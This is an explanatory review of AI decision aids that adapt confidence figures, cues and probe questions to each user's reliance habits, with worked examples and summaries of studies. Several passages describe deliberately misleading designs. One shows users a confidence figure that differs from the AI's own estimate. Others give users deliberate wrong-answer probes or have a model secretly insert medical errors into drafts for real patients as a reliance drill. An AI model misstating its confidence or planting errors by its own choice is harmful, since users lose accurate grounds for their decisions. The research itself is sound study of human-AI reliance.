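# AI confidence displays tailored to each user's reliance habits

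## Confidence, reliance and what can be tailored to one user

An AI decision aid is a program that recommends an answer, such as a diagnosis, to a person who then makes the decision. Many aids also show a confidence figure, which is the program's estimate of the probability that its answer is right. Some people follow the advice almost every time, and others hardly ever do. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces concern about both habits to the 1980s, when researchers found people following early computer decision aids even where the advice was clearly wrong, and operators of other control systems ignoring information they needed. One recent response is an aid that tracks how a particular person uses its advice and changes what that person sees on screen to correct the habit.

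Suppose two doctors, Ames and Boyd, look at the same patient's record, and the AI diagnoses pneumonia with 80% confidence. Ames usually accepts the AI's answers, while Boyd usually overrules them. Both screens show the diagnosis and the 80%, but Ames's adds a short note on why the illness might be something else, and Boyd's adds one on the evidence for pneumonia. A bolder design would also change the displayed confidence, perhaps to 70% for Ames and 88% for Boyd, even though the AI's own estimate is still 80%. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) showed similar notes to doctors diagnosing synthetic patients.

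### What the 80% means

An AI's confidence figures are calibrated when they match how often it is right. If a calibrated AI gives 80% confidence to 50 diagnoses and 60% to another 50, about 40 of the first group and 30 of the second will be right. If only 33 of the first group are right, the AI is overconfident at the 80% level, because its accuracy there is 66%. A single diagnosis cannot show whether the AI is calibrated, since an 80% answer should be wrong one time in five. Calibrated figures can also be unhelpful. An AI that is right 70% of the time and shows 70% beside every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its figure does not help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

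Srinivasan and Thomason built a calibrated assistant and an overconfident one. For the calibrated assistant, they drew a confidence at random between 50% and 95%, then made the answer correct with that probability. For the overconfident assistant, they drew the displayed confidence the same way but made the answer correct with a lower probability, drawn from between 50% and the displayed figure, with values near that figure more likely. An answer displayed at 80% would therefore be right about 70% of the time on average. Across all the problems, the calibrated assistant was right 71% of the time and the overconfident one 64%.

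Even a calibrated confidence figure can mislead a reader who misunderstands what it measures. In the interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), some people understood an AI's confidence as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as how far its sources agreed. A few thought it meant that the AI had already verified the answer, a belief that would give them little reason to check an answer marked 85%.

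### Measuring reliance

To measure how advice changes a decision, an experimenter needs to know what the person would have decided without it. In the usual protocol, the user therefore answers alone, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. This protocol comes from older psychological research on how people take advice from other people. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 asked for the user's own answer first. In Srinivasan and Thomason's version, each participant worked through 30 problems this way, learned the correct answer after each, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

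The standard measures include only cases where the user's first answer differs from the AI's. Among these cases, over-reliance is the fraction of wrong AI answers that the user switches to, and under-reliance is the fraction of correct AI answers that the user does not switch to.

| User's first answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The AI's | Correct reliance on the AI |
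| Wrong | Right | The user's own | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | The user's own | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | The AI's | Over-reliance |
| Same as the AI's | Right or wrong | Either | No evidence about reliance |

In a hypothetical example, Ames and Boyd each see 100 patients and at first disagree with the AI on 30. In each set of 30, the AI is right about 20 and wrong about 10. Ames switches to the AI's answer on 18 of the 20 and 7 of the 10, so Ames's under-reliance is 10% and over-reliance is 70%. Boyd switches on 4 of the 20 and 1 of the 10, so Boyd's under-reliance is 80% and over-reliance is 10%.

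On the other 70 patients, each doctor had reached the AI's answer before seeing it. Suppose both doctors keep those answers. Boyd switched to the AI's answer on 5 of the 30 patients where they had disagreed, but Boyd's final answers match the AI's on 75 of 100 patients, which makes Boyd look more reliant on it. The 70 matches would have been the same if Boyd had never seen the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), which used these measures in a study of lay people telling colds from influenza and dengue, excludes such cases for this reason.

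Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) set out the four disagreement outcomes in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They also argue that it matters ethically whether the AI led a competent person into an error or the person would have made it anyway, which is a reason to record the person's first answer. An older scoring method ignores this difference. It counts a doctor as over-relying if they pick the wrong disease alone, see the AI pick the same one and keep their answer. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of their 22 studies used this older method, so over-reliance rates from different papers are often not comparable.

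Two fractions are needed because the overall switch rate doesn't separate switches to right answers from switches to wrong ones. Ames switches in 25 of 30 disagreements. A colleague who switched to all 20 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones would have the same switch rate, but would accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than Ames. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, about 200 people sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake. Without explanations, they failed to adopt right advice about 70% of the time and adopted wrong advice about 28% of the time. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, people failed to adopt right advice 61% of the time, a drop on the edge of statistical significance, and the rate of adopting wrong advice did not change significantly. The explanations made people somewhat better at using the AI, rather than simply more compliant.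 However, the experimenters had picked the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong, a much higher error rate than most people would accept from an adviser.

These measures have two weaknesses for tailoring. First, disagreements are scarce. Thirty problems may yield a dozen for one person, and fewer in each group once they are split by whether the AI was right. Srinivasan and Thomason pooled interactions across users partly because scores for single users varied so much. Pooling is a sound way to test a design, but it doesn't help a program decide what to show Ames today. Second, the protocol may change the habit it measures, because a person who has already worked out an answer has a reason to defend it. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, therefore use a looser definition, how often a person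 relies on a wrong recommendation, which also covers screens that show the advice from the start.

### Trust, reliance and skill

Trust is what the user believes about the AI, and reliance is what the user does with its advice. The two don't always match. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice, having decided that it is still the best option available. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which radiologists rated identical advice lower when it carried an AI label, but the label changed neither their accuracy nor how far they relied on the advice.

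The measured correlation between trust and reliance depends a good deal on the method of analysis. Srinivasan and Thomason found correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between trust scores and switch rates. The doctors in their study accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.425 between how much people reported relying on an AI and how often they followed its advice, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. The tasks and questionnaires differ, but much of the gap probably arises because Srinivasan and Thomason sorted all interactions into bins by trust score and correlated the bins' averages, which removes most of the differences between individuals. A system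 that tailors to one person has to handle those differences, so a trust questionnaire is a weak guide to what that person will do.

Some systems are designed to combine trust and reliance in one measure. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that keeps a running estimate of the user's trust. Nearly 85% of the weight in that estimate goes to whether the user accepts or rejects the system's output, and the rest goes to the user's ratings, so the estimate mostly measures reliance.

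A high under-reliance score does not by itself show that a person needs correcting, because its meaning depends on how accurate the person and the AI are. Suppose Boyd, working alone, is right about 95% of patients and the AI about 80%, with two possible diagnoses and independent errors. They will disagree on about 23 patients in 100, and Boyd will be right on 19 of those. If Boyd always ignored the AI, Boyd's under-reliance score would be 100%, the worst possible, but final accuracy would be 95%. If Boyd always followed the AI, under-reliance would fall to zero and accuracy to 80%. Real users can also be more accurate than the AI advising them. In Srinivasan and Thomason's study, doctors working alone got 74% right, slightly more than the AI's 71%.

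People's beliefs about their own skill can also affect their reliance. *Annie, Are You Okay?* also reports an experiment in which participants who overestimated their performance under-relied on an accurate AI. If Boyd under-relies for this reason, a note defending the AI's reasoning addresses the wrong belief. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), some participants over-relied much more than others even though all were equally expert at the task, and each person's rate of over-reliance held steady through the session.

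### What a system can change

Designers can tailor three things on the screen: the confidence figure, the cues around it, and whether and when the advice appears. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) instead groups designs by whether they are meant to give information, make people think harder, or teach them about the AI's limits. Designs that belong together under one scheme can be separated under the other. For example, a warning and a forced pause are both cues, but the warning gives information while the pause makes people think. A training course before the work begins changes nothing on the screen, so it does not count as tailoring here.

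Cues are the most familiar thing to tailor to a user. Srinivasan and Thomason added a supporting explanation when a user's trust rating was 4 or lower, and a counter-explanation, giving reasons the AI might be wrong, when the rating was above 8. In a separate test, they made high-trust users wait ten seconds before answering. Ding and colleagues estimate both the user's trust and the AI's trustworthiness, and show a warning when the two differ too much.

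Other designs control whether, when and in what form people get advice. Swaroop and colleagues gave people logic puzzles framed as treating alien patients and varied whether the AI's recommendation came before the person's first answer, after it or not at all. A system that Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, described in 2026 chooses between a full recommendation, a partial explanation and no answer. It takes account of the AI's confidence, the user's skill at the task and their "need for cognition", a psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys hard thinking. Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, built a tool that learns by trial which form of help suits each person. The options include expert consensus and a language model's prediction.

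Experimenters alter the confidence figure less than any other part of the display, and none of the designs just described raises or lowers it for a particular person. When researchers do alter it, they tend to do so for whole groups. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), one group saw reversed figures, so that higher confidence went with lower accuracy. Caution may explain part of this. Unlike a ten-second pause, "70%" is a claim about how likely the diagnosis is to be right, and Ames may well act on it.

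Many adaptive displays are not tailored to a person. A display is tailored if Ames and Boyd would see different screens for the same patient because of their habits. If both would see the same screen, but a different one for a harder patient, the system is adapting to the question. A 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which Schemmer and colleagues list among their predecessors, adapted to the question by varying the explanations with the AI's confidence. A population-level adjustment adapts to neither the user nor the question. For example, in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou fitted a single change in displayed confidence to pooled data and applied it for everyone.

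Real systems adapt to both the question and the person. Swaroop and colleagues take account of the puzzle's difficulty and the AI's uncertainty as well as the person. Their rules withhold an uncertain recommendation from people who over-rely. People who don't over-rely may still see it, because they tend to check it, and ruling out a wrong answer can help them find the right one faster. When a policy like that beats a fixed display, some of the gain may come from adapting to the question rather than to the person.

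## How a system estimates one person's over-reliance

A program can withhold uncertain recommendations from people who over-rely only if it can identify those people. It has to do this from a few minutes of use, usually without a record of which of its recommendations were wrong. The difficulty depends on how stable over-reliance is. If it is a lasting trait, one good measurement would remain valid for years and across tasks. If it is a passing state, brought on by tiredness or a deadline, the measurement soon goes out of date. If it is mostly a response to the task, a score from one task is of little use in the next.

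### Trait, state or task

The main evidence that a person's over-reliance is stable comes from *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. In its second experiment, 316 people solved logic puzzles for 20 minutes, some with on-screen timers. The researchers divided those who had AI help into a higher and a lower half by over-reliance, once for the first ten minutes and again for the last ten. A person's half in the first period predicted their half in the second, with or without timers. The test statistics correspond to about two-thirds of people staying in the same half, compared with 50% expected by chance.

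The underlying habit may be steadier than the changes between halves suggest. At the pace people worked, they met only about two to six pieces of bad advice in each ten minutes, so luck alone would have changed some of their results. But the form of help may also explain some of the persistence, because it affects over-reliance and each person kept the same form throughout (advice before their own answer, advice after it, or a random mix).

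Timers also increased over-reliance when the advice came first, with people following 59% of the bad recommendations with timers and 41% without them. In the study's other experiment, people worked four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without a timer. Over-reliance in the first shift predicted over-reliance in the other three among people who started with a timer, but not among the 41 who started without one (p = 0.64). That group is small, but the researchers thought the likely reason was that once people had worked against the clock, they kept working that way after it was gone. Both experiments lasted a single sitting, so we can't tell from either whether the same people would over-rely a week later.

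The rate also depends on other circumstances. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes experiments in which people rejected 42% of faulty AI advice when they had incentives to answer correctly, up from 20%. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, people estimated the size of crowds in photographs, and the same person gave more weight to advice on hard pictures than on easy ones.

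Personality questionnaires mostly fail to predict over-reliance, which suggests that it isn't mainly a trait. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs* found no significant link with any personality measure, only hints that over-reliance was lower among people high in neuroticism or in need for cognition. Swaroop and colleagues (2025) first found that people who over-relied had significantly lower need for cognition and openness to experience. Neither link was significant in their larger follow-up, though three others were. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), none of the six measures taken before the task, including need for cognition and general trust in AI, correlated with over-reliance. The students' trust in the chatbot after the task did (r = 0.44), but a system that must choose a display at the start can't use that measurement.

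Results for reliance in general are also mixed. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both* (2024) found less reliance on advice among older people and those higher in openness. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found no relationship between reliance and age, gender, education or employment. Researchers also disagree about whether need for cognition should increase or decrease reliance. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study of dermatologists, started from the hypothesis that it increases reliance, partly because earlier work had found that analytical thinkers were more willing to change their decisions after using an algorithm.

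The strength of the links in the two puzzle studies is unclear because the printed correlations do not fit their p-values. For example, a correlation of −0.41 among 147 people should give a p-value far below the printed 0.038. Only the direction of the links and the claim of significance are usable. Swaroop and colleagues conclude that a system should learn the habit from what a person does in the current task.

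### Probe questions

Over-reliance is hard to measure from behaviour because it shows only when the AI is wrong, and outside an experiment nobody may know when that is. A user who accepts nine recommendations in ten may be careless or may simply have a good AI. Swaroop and colleagues addressed this with probe questions. The system picks a question whose answer it already has, deliberately recommends a wrong answer, and records whether the user adopts it.

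The first experiment used data from 147 people, who each had 20 minutes to solve as many of the alien-patient puzzles as they could. Each puzzle gave a list of symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. The AI was designed to recommend the best medicine 60% of the time, a valid but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. During the first ten minutes, every fourth question was a probe, starting with the third. Participants got no feedback, so they could not learn from a probe that the AI had misled them.

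Each participant saw one of four types of probe, in which the puzzle was either easy or hard and the wrong advice came either before or after the person's own answer. The researchers then calculated how often each person had adopted a suboptimal recommendation in the first ten minutes, and called the upper half of the group "overreliers". They fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict that label from a person's response to the probes.

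After two probes, which took six minutes on average, the model put 92% of people in the correct half. Adding response times, overall reliance and personality scores did not improve its accuracy. Easy probes worked better than hard ones, as the researchers had expected, because many people will rely on the AI when a puzzle is hard, but someone who follows wrong advice on an easy puzzle probably hasn't checked it. The timing of the advice made no significant difference, although the researchers had expected probes to work better when it came first, since a person who has already solved the puzzle is harder to sway. Easy probes with the advice second performed marginally best, and the researchers used these in a follow-up experiment that tailored the help people saw.

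The 92% figure appears to apply only to the best type of probe, which about a quarter of the participants saw. With about 37 people, 92% means about three mistakes, and the statistical uncertainty runs from roughly 79% to 97%.

The prediction is also partly circular. The paper's introduction describes predicting over-reliance on "subsequent trials", but the label was based on all the questions in the first ten minutes, including the probes. At the participants' average pace, a person would have seen bad advice perhaps five or six times in those ten minutes, and two of those times were the probes used to make the prediction. Following both therefore made a person more likely to be placed in the upper half. A better test would have excluded the probes from the label.

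The "overrelier" label is also relative, because it applies to the upper half of this group. Half the group would get it even if everyone relied on the AI sensibly. Ames, who adopts 70% of wrong advice, would not get the label in a group where most people adopt 80%, while Boyd, who adopts 10%, would get it among colleagues who adopt 5%.

The scores behind the label can also be above zero for someone who never over-relies on the AI, because they include cases where the person would have chosen the same wrong medicine alone. Swaroop and colleagues argue that such coincidences are rare and raise everyone's score by about the same amount. That would be good enough for ranking people, but not for deciding whether a particular rate is too high.

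Wrong-answer probes also miss under-reliance. Boyd, who rejects nearly all of the AI's advice, will pass almost all of them. To detect this, the system would need questions with known answers that Boyd initially gets wrong and the AI gets right. It could ask these without deliberately giving wrong advice.

### Sorting people and measuring them

Two probes can sort people into groups, but they are too few to measure how much any one person over-relies. Suppose a program has no data on Ames and treats every over-reliance rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). Ames then follows the wrong advice on both probes, which has a probability of θ × θ if his true rate is θ. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability curve for the rate, 3θ², which rises steeply as θ approaches 1. The average rate under this curve is 0.75. The probability that the rate lies below any value θ is θ³, so the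 middle 95% of the curve runs from the cube root of 0.025, about 0.29, to the cube root of 0.975, about 0.99.

| Wrong probes followed | Estimated rate | 95% interval | Chance that the rate is above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 0.25 | 0.01 to 0.71 | 12.5% |
| 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.09 to 0.91 | 50% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.75 | 0.29 to 0.99 | 87.5% |
| 15 of 20 | 0.73 | 0.53 to 0.89 | 98.7% |

By the program's estimate, the odds are now seven to one that Ames follows more than half of all wrong advice, but the rate could still be anywhere from a third to nearly all. Estimating a rate near 0.75 to within ten percentage points would take about 70 probes. With one probe in every four questions, that is about four hours of work at the experiment's pace.

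Sorting people works well when their reliance differs a lot. In the pilot studies for *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs*, many participants said they either ignored the AI or relied on it heavily. If half of a group follows 10% of wrong advice and the other half follows 80%, a program that gives each person two probes and labels anyone who follows at least one as an overrelier will be right about 88% of the time. If the two halves follow 35% and 55% instead, the same rule is right only 61% of the time. The success rate from the alien puzzles may therefore not apply to a hospital department whose doctors have similar training and habits.

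For a system with two settings, such as showing or withholding uncertain advice, it may be enough to sort users by how much they over-rely on the advice. A system that lowers the displayed confidence by an amount fitted to each user needs something closer to a measurement of that user's over-reliance.

### Estimates from ordinary use

Probes take time and depend on misleading people, so it would be better to infer the habit from ordinary usage records. Srinivasan and Thomason tried this for trust. Their explanations and pauses depended on users rating their trust after every problem, which few people would put up with at work. They therefore fitted five methods of estimating the rating from the session's history on 45 sessions and tested them on another 30.

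| Estimator | What it uses | Correlation with reported trust | F1, high trust | F1, low trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIAcc5 | The AI's accuracy on the last five problems | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0.458 |
| CapabilityDiff | The AI's accuracy so far minus that of the user's first answers | 0.248 | 0.382 | 0.500 |
| SmoothOutcomes | A running score of the AI's right and wrong answers | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.447 |
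| SmoothConfs | The same score, weighted by the AI's confidence | 0.430 | 0.486 | 0.423 |
| TrustEffectModel | A regression predicting how each problem changes trust | 0.509 | 0.392 | 0.498 |

Most of these methods are simple. In SmoothOutcomes, the score starts at zero. After each problem, the program multiplies the latest result (+1 if the AI was right, −1 if it was wrong) by a fraction r, multiplies the old score by 1 − r, and adds the two. If r is 0.2, two right answers raise the score to 0.20 and then 0.36, and a wrong one lowers it to about 0.09.

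The best correlation on the test sessions, 0.509, accounts for about a quarter of the variation in reported trust. The F1 score combines the share of real high-trust or low-trust moments that the program catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. No estimator scored above 0.5, which is what a program would score if it caught half of the low-trust moments and half of its alarms were false. If such a program decided when to show Ames a counter-explanation, it would show many of them at the wrong moment.

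A more basic problem for tailoring is that AIAcc5, SmoothOutcomes and SmoothConfs use only the AI's performance. If Ames and Boyd saw the same 30 problems with the same advice, all three estimators would give them identical trust scores, however differently they behaved. The estimators predict how much a typical user would trust the AI after a given series of right and wrong answers. They also need the correct answer after every problem, which was available in the experiment but often isn't in a clinic.

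The model in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (2023) uses a person's history of working with an AI, including which tasks they handed over and when they saw a cue, to predict whether they will rely on the AI for the next task, with and without a cue. The model does not use the correct answers, so it predicts reliance in general and cannot by itself identify when relying would be a mistake.

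Mouse and keyboard activity may help a system estimate how much a person over-relies on AI. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 people a chatbot with errors planted in its answers and logged their clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting. The participants ranked survival items, summarised an article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. For the summary and the trip, the over-reliance score was the share of planted errors left in the finished work. While planning the trip, people with high scores typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People with low scores did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text afterwards. They were also more likely to start by reading the task page.

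The researchers needed planted errors to discover these signs, but a program could watch for them without giving anyone extra wrong advice. Most of the signs were tied to a single task. The copying pattern came from the trip task, and rapid switching between the chatbot and the answer page came from the ranking quiz. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests a sign that might apply to more tasks: people who rely heavily on an AI and rarely check its sources may be over-relying even when the standard measures show no problem. While the AI happens to be right, this habit does them no harm and doesn't show in their results.

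A language model could also read the conversation and judge the user's state directly. Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States*, had three language models rate call-centre conversations repeatedly and checked whether the ratings agreed. Only 31 of 213 measures were reliable enough. The measures covered states such as emotion and engagement, and the models are now old, so the result does not rule out a good reliance detector. Some measures were stable when averaged but too erratic to use as single scores. A program that tailored its display to those single scores would react to noise from its own model as if the user had changed.

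### Estimating skill as well

As with Boyd's under-reliance, a high over-reliance score does not always need correcting. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be less of a problem when the AI is much more accurate than the user. If a trainee is right about 60% of patients and an AI is right about 95%, with two possible diagnoses and independent errors, they will disagree on 41 patients in 100. The AI will be right on 38 of these and the trainee on 3.

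A trainee who always follows the AI has an over-reliance rate of 100% and will fail every probe, but still gets 95% of patients right. Suppose a warning persuades the trainee to keep their own answer in a quarter of disagreements, chosen without knowing who is right. On average, this corrects fewer than one of the 3 cases where only the trainee was right and adds between 9 and 10 errors among the 38 where only the AI was right, so accuracy falls to about 86%. A warning would improve the trainee's accuracy only if it helped them identify the AI's mistakes.

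*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) builds this comparison into its definition of over-reliance, which is following AI advice on a problem the user would solve better alone. By that definition, the trainee over-relies on 3 patients in 100. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) uses a simulation to measure both how often users over-rely and how much harm it does. On hard tasks, simulated users over-relied most with a poor AI, but the harm was moderate because they would also have done badly alone. With a good AI, they over-relied less than half as often, but the harm was more than twice as great because they deferred too much and rarely used their own judgement. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they suggest that the person with the highest over-reliance score may not be the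 one who most needs help.

Measuring a person's skill requires some of the work that a quick estimate was meant to avoid. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses the person's own first answers to calculate the best result possible from combining them with the AI's answers, then compares that with the person's actual result. A program would need such first answers, at least sometimes, on questions whose correct answers later become known. If the trainee gets 12 of 20 such questions right, a uniform prior gives a 95% interval for their accuracy from about 38% to 78%, so the program couldn't be sure whether the trainee was more accurate than an AI that is right 70% of the time.

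### Reliance drills at work

The reliance drill that Hunter and colleagues propose is a workplace counterpart to probe questions. An organisation secretly puts a mistake into the AI's output during ordinary work and sees whether the employee catches it. Hunter and colleagues compare the drill to the fake scam emails that companies send their own staff to test whether they will click.

The main example is an AI that drafts doctors' replies to patients. In perhaps one email in a thousand, the model would receive a hidden instruction to include a small but medically important error. If the doctor tried to send the email, the system would block it, tell the doctor about the mistake and flag them as possibly over-reliant. Swaroop and colleagues foresee a difficulty with probes in medicine, which is that doctors would know if a patient was fake. This design avoids that by putting the error in a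 draft reply to a real patient.

The organisation first has to choose a mistake for the drill. Nearly everyone will catch one that is too obvious, and missing a trivial one is weak evidence of over-reliance. Where there is no clear threshold, Hunter and colleagues suggest using errors of varying severity and treating a missed serious error as stronger evidence. The organisation then weighs the risk of running the drill. In some settings, such as the command of nuclear weapons, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a separate training environment. Afterwards, the organisation checks for harm, such as anxious staff, doctors who become too sceptical of good advice, and employees who switch to outside AI tools that nobody monitors. It also corrects any over-reliance, starting with a simple warning and moving to a training course if the problem continues.

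If only one email in a thousand is a drill, drills are a slow way to learn about one person. A doctor who sends 50 such emails a day would get a drill about once every 20 working days. Collecting two results would take around two months. Collecting the 20 in the last row of the earlier table would take well over a year, and by then the doctor's habits and the AI would probably both have changed. Drills are much better for measuring a whole workforce. If 200 doctors each get one drill and 80 miss the error, the hospital knows that its overall miss rate is about 40%, give or take 7 points, though it still knows very little about any one of the 80.

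Hunter and colleagues report no results from real drills, but they outline a trial with about 150 medical students. One group would answer difficult questions alone, another would have AI help, and a third would have the same help plus one or two altered answers, with feedback afterwards. If the third group scored worse overall than the second, the drills might have taught students to reject advice they should have taken.

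## Cues that appear when a user trusts the AI too much or too little

Once a system has estimated how a person uses its advice, the simplest thing it can do is add a cue when the person seems to be trusting it too much or too little. Okamura and Yamada (2020) set out an early version of this idea in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*. Most earlier designs displayed information about the AI's reliability constantly, but Okamura and Yamada doubted that this would help someone who already trusted the AI too much. A person who always hands a task to the machine never finds out how well they would have done it themselves, so they never get the evidence that might change the habit. Okamura and Yamada intended a well-timed cue to interrupt this pattern.

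### Comparing the user with the AI

The method applies to jobs that either the person or the AI could do. It starts from three probabilities. P_auto is the chance that the AI will do the task correctly, P_man is the chance that the person will, and P_trust is the person's own estimate of P_auto. The person also has an estimate of their own ability, written P̂_man. Okamura and Yamada then define the two errors with pairs of inequalities:

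- Over-trust: P_trust > P̂_man and P_man > P_auto
- Under-trust: P_trust < P̂_man and P_man < P_auto

People over-trust the AI when they think it is better than they are at the task but it is worse, and under-trust it when they think it is worse but it is better. This definition counts only mistaken beliefs that lead to the wrong choice, so the trainee from the previous section, who always follows a much more accurate AI, does not over-trust it. Neither does someone who thinks an AI with 90% accuracy is right 99% of the time, as long as they would be right less than 90% of the time alone.

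A program can't observe beliefs, so it infers the first inequality in each pair from what the person does. If the person hands the task to the AI, the program assumes they think the AI is better. The program needs outside estimates for the second inequality, showing how well the AI and the person perform under current conditions. These could come from sensor data or practice runs.

The weak step is inferring what users believe about the AI from whether they choose to rely on it. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers treat trust and reliance as separate ideas but measure them in largely the same way. People may also hand over a task to save time. Okamura and Yamada suggest allowing for this by multiplying P_man by a factor γ, which is below 1 for someone with a reason to avoid manual work. If a person would be right 86% of the time and the AI 50%,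 handing over the task normally counts as over-trust. With a γ of 0.5, the person's 86% becomes 43%, which is below the AI's 50%, so handing over the task no longer counts as over-trust. Okamura and Yamada did not use this correction in their experiment.

The program shows a cue when the person has just chosen the AI for a task that would have been better done manually, and also did so on at least one of the previous two tasks. Three tasks is a very short record from which to judge a habit.

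### The drone experiments

In the first test, people flew a simulated drone along a road and looked for potholes at a series of checkpoints. At each one, they could use the drone's automatic inspection or study the photograph themselves. Automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in fine weather. After six checkpoints, a thunderstorm began and automatic inspection's accuracy fell to 50%, while people inspecting by eye were still right about 86% of the time. An on-screen indicator showed the drone's current reliability throughout. Participants never learned whether an inspection had been correct.

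Of the 194 participants, 78 strayed from the route and ran out of time, which left 116 for the analysis. One group got no cues. The others got a red warning triangle, a falling tone, an animated drone with cartoon eyes, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea."

| Cue | People | Manual inspection, fine weather | Manual inspection, storm | Accuracy, storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 15% | 22% | 60% |
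| Warning triangle | 18 | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 29 | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon eyes | 19 | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Without cues, people barely changed their behaviour when the storm came, despite the thunder, the darkened screen and the indicator. Compared with no cue, the written message nearly tripled manual inspection, while none of the other cues made a significant difference. Okamura and Yamada thought the message worked because it mentioned the person's choice and so pointed to something they could do, while the triangle only signalled that something was wrong.

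Accuracy did not differ significantly across the five groups. A second measure, how well the inspections separated damaged roads from sound ones, was significantly better with the message than without cues. There may have been too little data to detect a difference in accuracy. If manual inspections are correct about 88% of the time and automatic ones 50%, the manual inspection rates in the table imply accuracy of about 58% without cues and 74% with the message, close to the observed 60% and 72%.

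It is less clear that the tailoring mattered. The program counted manual inspection as the better choice for everyone during the storm, so it could have shown all participants the message as soon as the weather changed. The experiment had no group that received the message this way. Its result supports giving people a clear prompt in a storm, but not necessarily waiting until each person has made two bad choices.

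Okamura and Yamada (2020) tested both overtrust and undertrust in a follow-up, *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*. Seventy people each inspected 24 checkpoints while the weather changed twice. With the written message, participants who started in fine weather increased their manual inspections from 19% to 50% when the storm came, then reduced them to 22% when the sky cleared. Without the message, the rates were 23%, 28% and 26%.

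The evidence on under-trust is weaker. Among people who started in a storm, manual inspection fell from 45% to 22% in fine weather with the message, and from 46% to 32% without it. Only the first fall was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the message caused a larger fall, because the difference between the two groups in fine weather was 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11.

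Okamura's (2020) doctoral dissertation, *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation*, describes a third experiment that replaced the separate inspections with continuous flying. Participants could take over from the autopilot at any time, and the program estimated their reliance from the last 12 seconds. Among the 32 people analysed, those who received cues strayed an average of 2.4 metres from the course, compared with 3.5 metres for those who did not (p = 0.06). The autopilot alone strayed 2.7 metres, and people steering alone strayed 3.1. Without cues, person and autopilot together did worse than either one alone. The cues affected behaviour less than in the earlier experiments, possibly because it is hard to read a message while steering.

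### Predicting the effect of a cue

The drone program detected a pattern of bad choices but could not predict whether a cue would change the next one. *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, by Fukuchi and Yamada, addresses this with a method called Pred-RC. It uses the reliance model described earlier, a neural network that predicts how likely the person is to use the AI with and without a cue. Pred-RC compares both probabilities with the AI's chance of success and shows the cue only if it would bring the person's reliance sufficiently closer to that chance.

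In one case from the experiment, the AI had an 85.4% chance of success. The network predicted that the person would use it with a probability of 65.7% with the cue and 34.9% without. The cue would therefore reduce the gap from 50.5 percentage points to 19.7, so the program showed it. The person chose the AI, which was right. (The paper's printed formula has the final inequality the wrong way round, but its explanation and examples follow the rule given here.)

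People had to read distorted letters in 60 images. For each image, they chose whether to type the answer themselves or let the AI do it, and the cue was the AI's confidence figure. The AI was good at some styles of image and very bad at others, so people could learn when to use it. The network, trained on data from 151 people, predicted their choices with 81.6% accuracy.

Another 52 people then worked with Pred-RC. Fukuchi and Yamada scored how well their choices matched the AI's successes, and compared the scores with those of people from the earlier data collection who had seen cues at random times. As the number of cues fell, the score fell with random timing but hardly changed with Pred-RC. People using Pred-RC therefore needed fewer cues to do about as well, which is useful if a robot has to speak each one aloud. The comparison is also a good test of whether timing matters, although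 the two groups did not take part at the same time.

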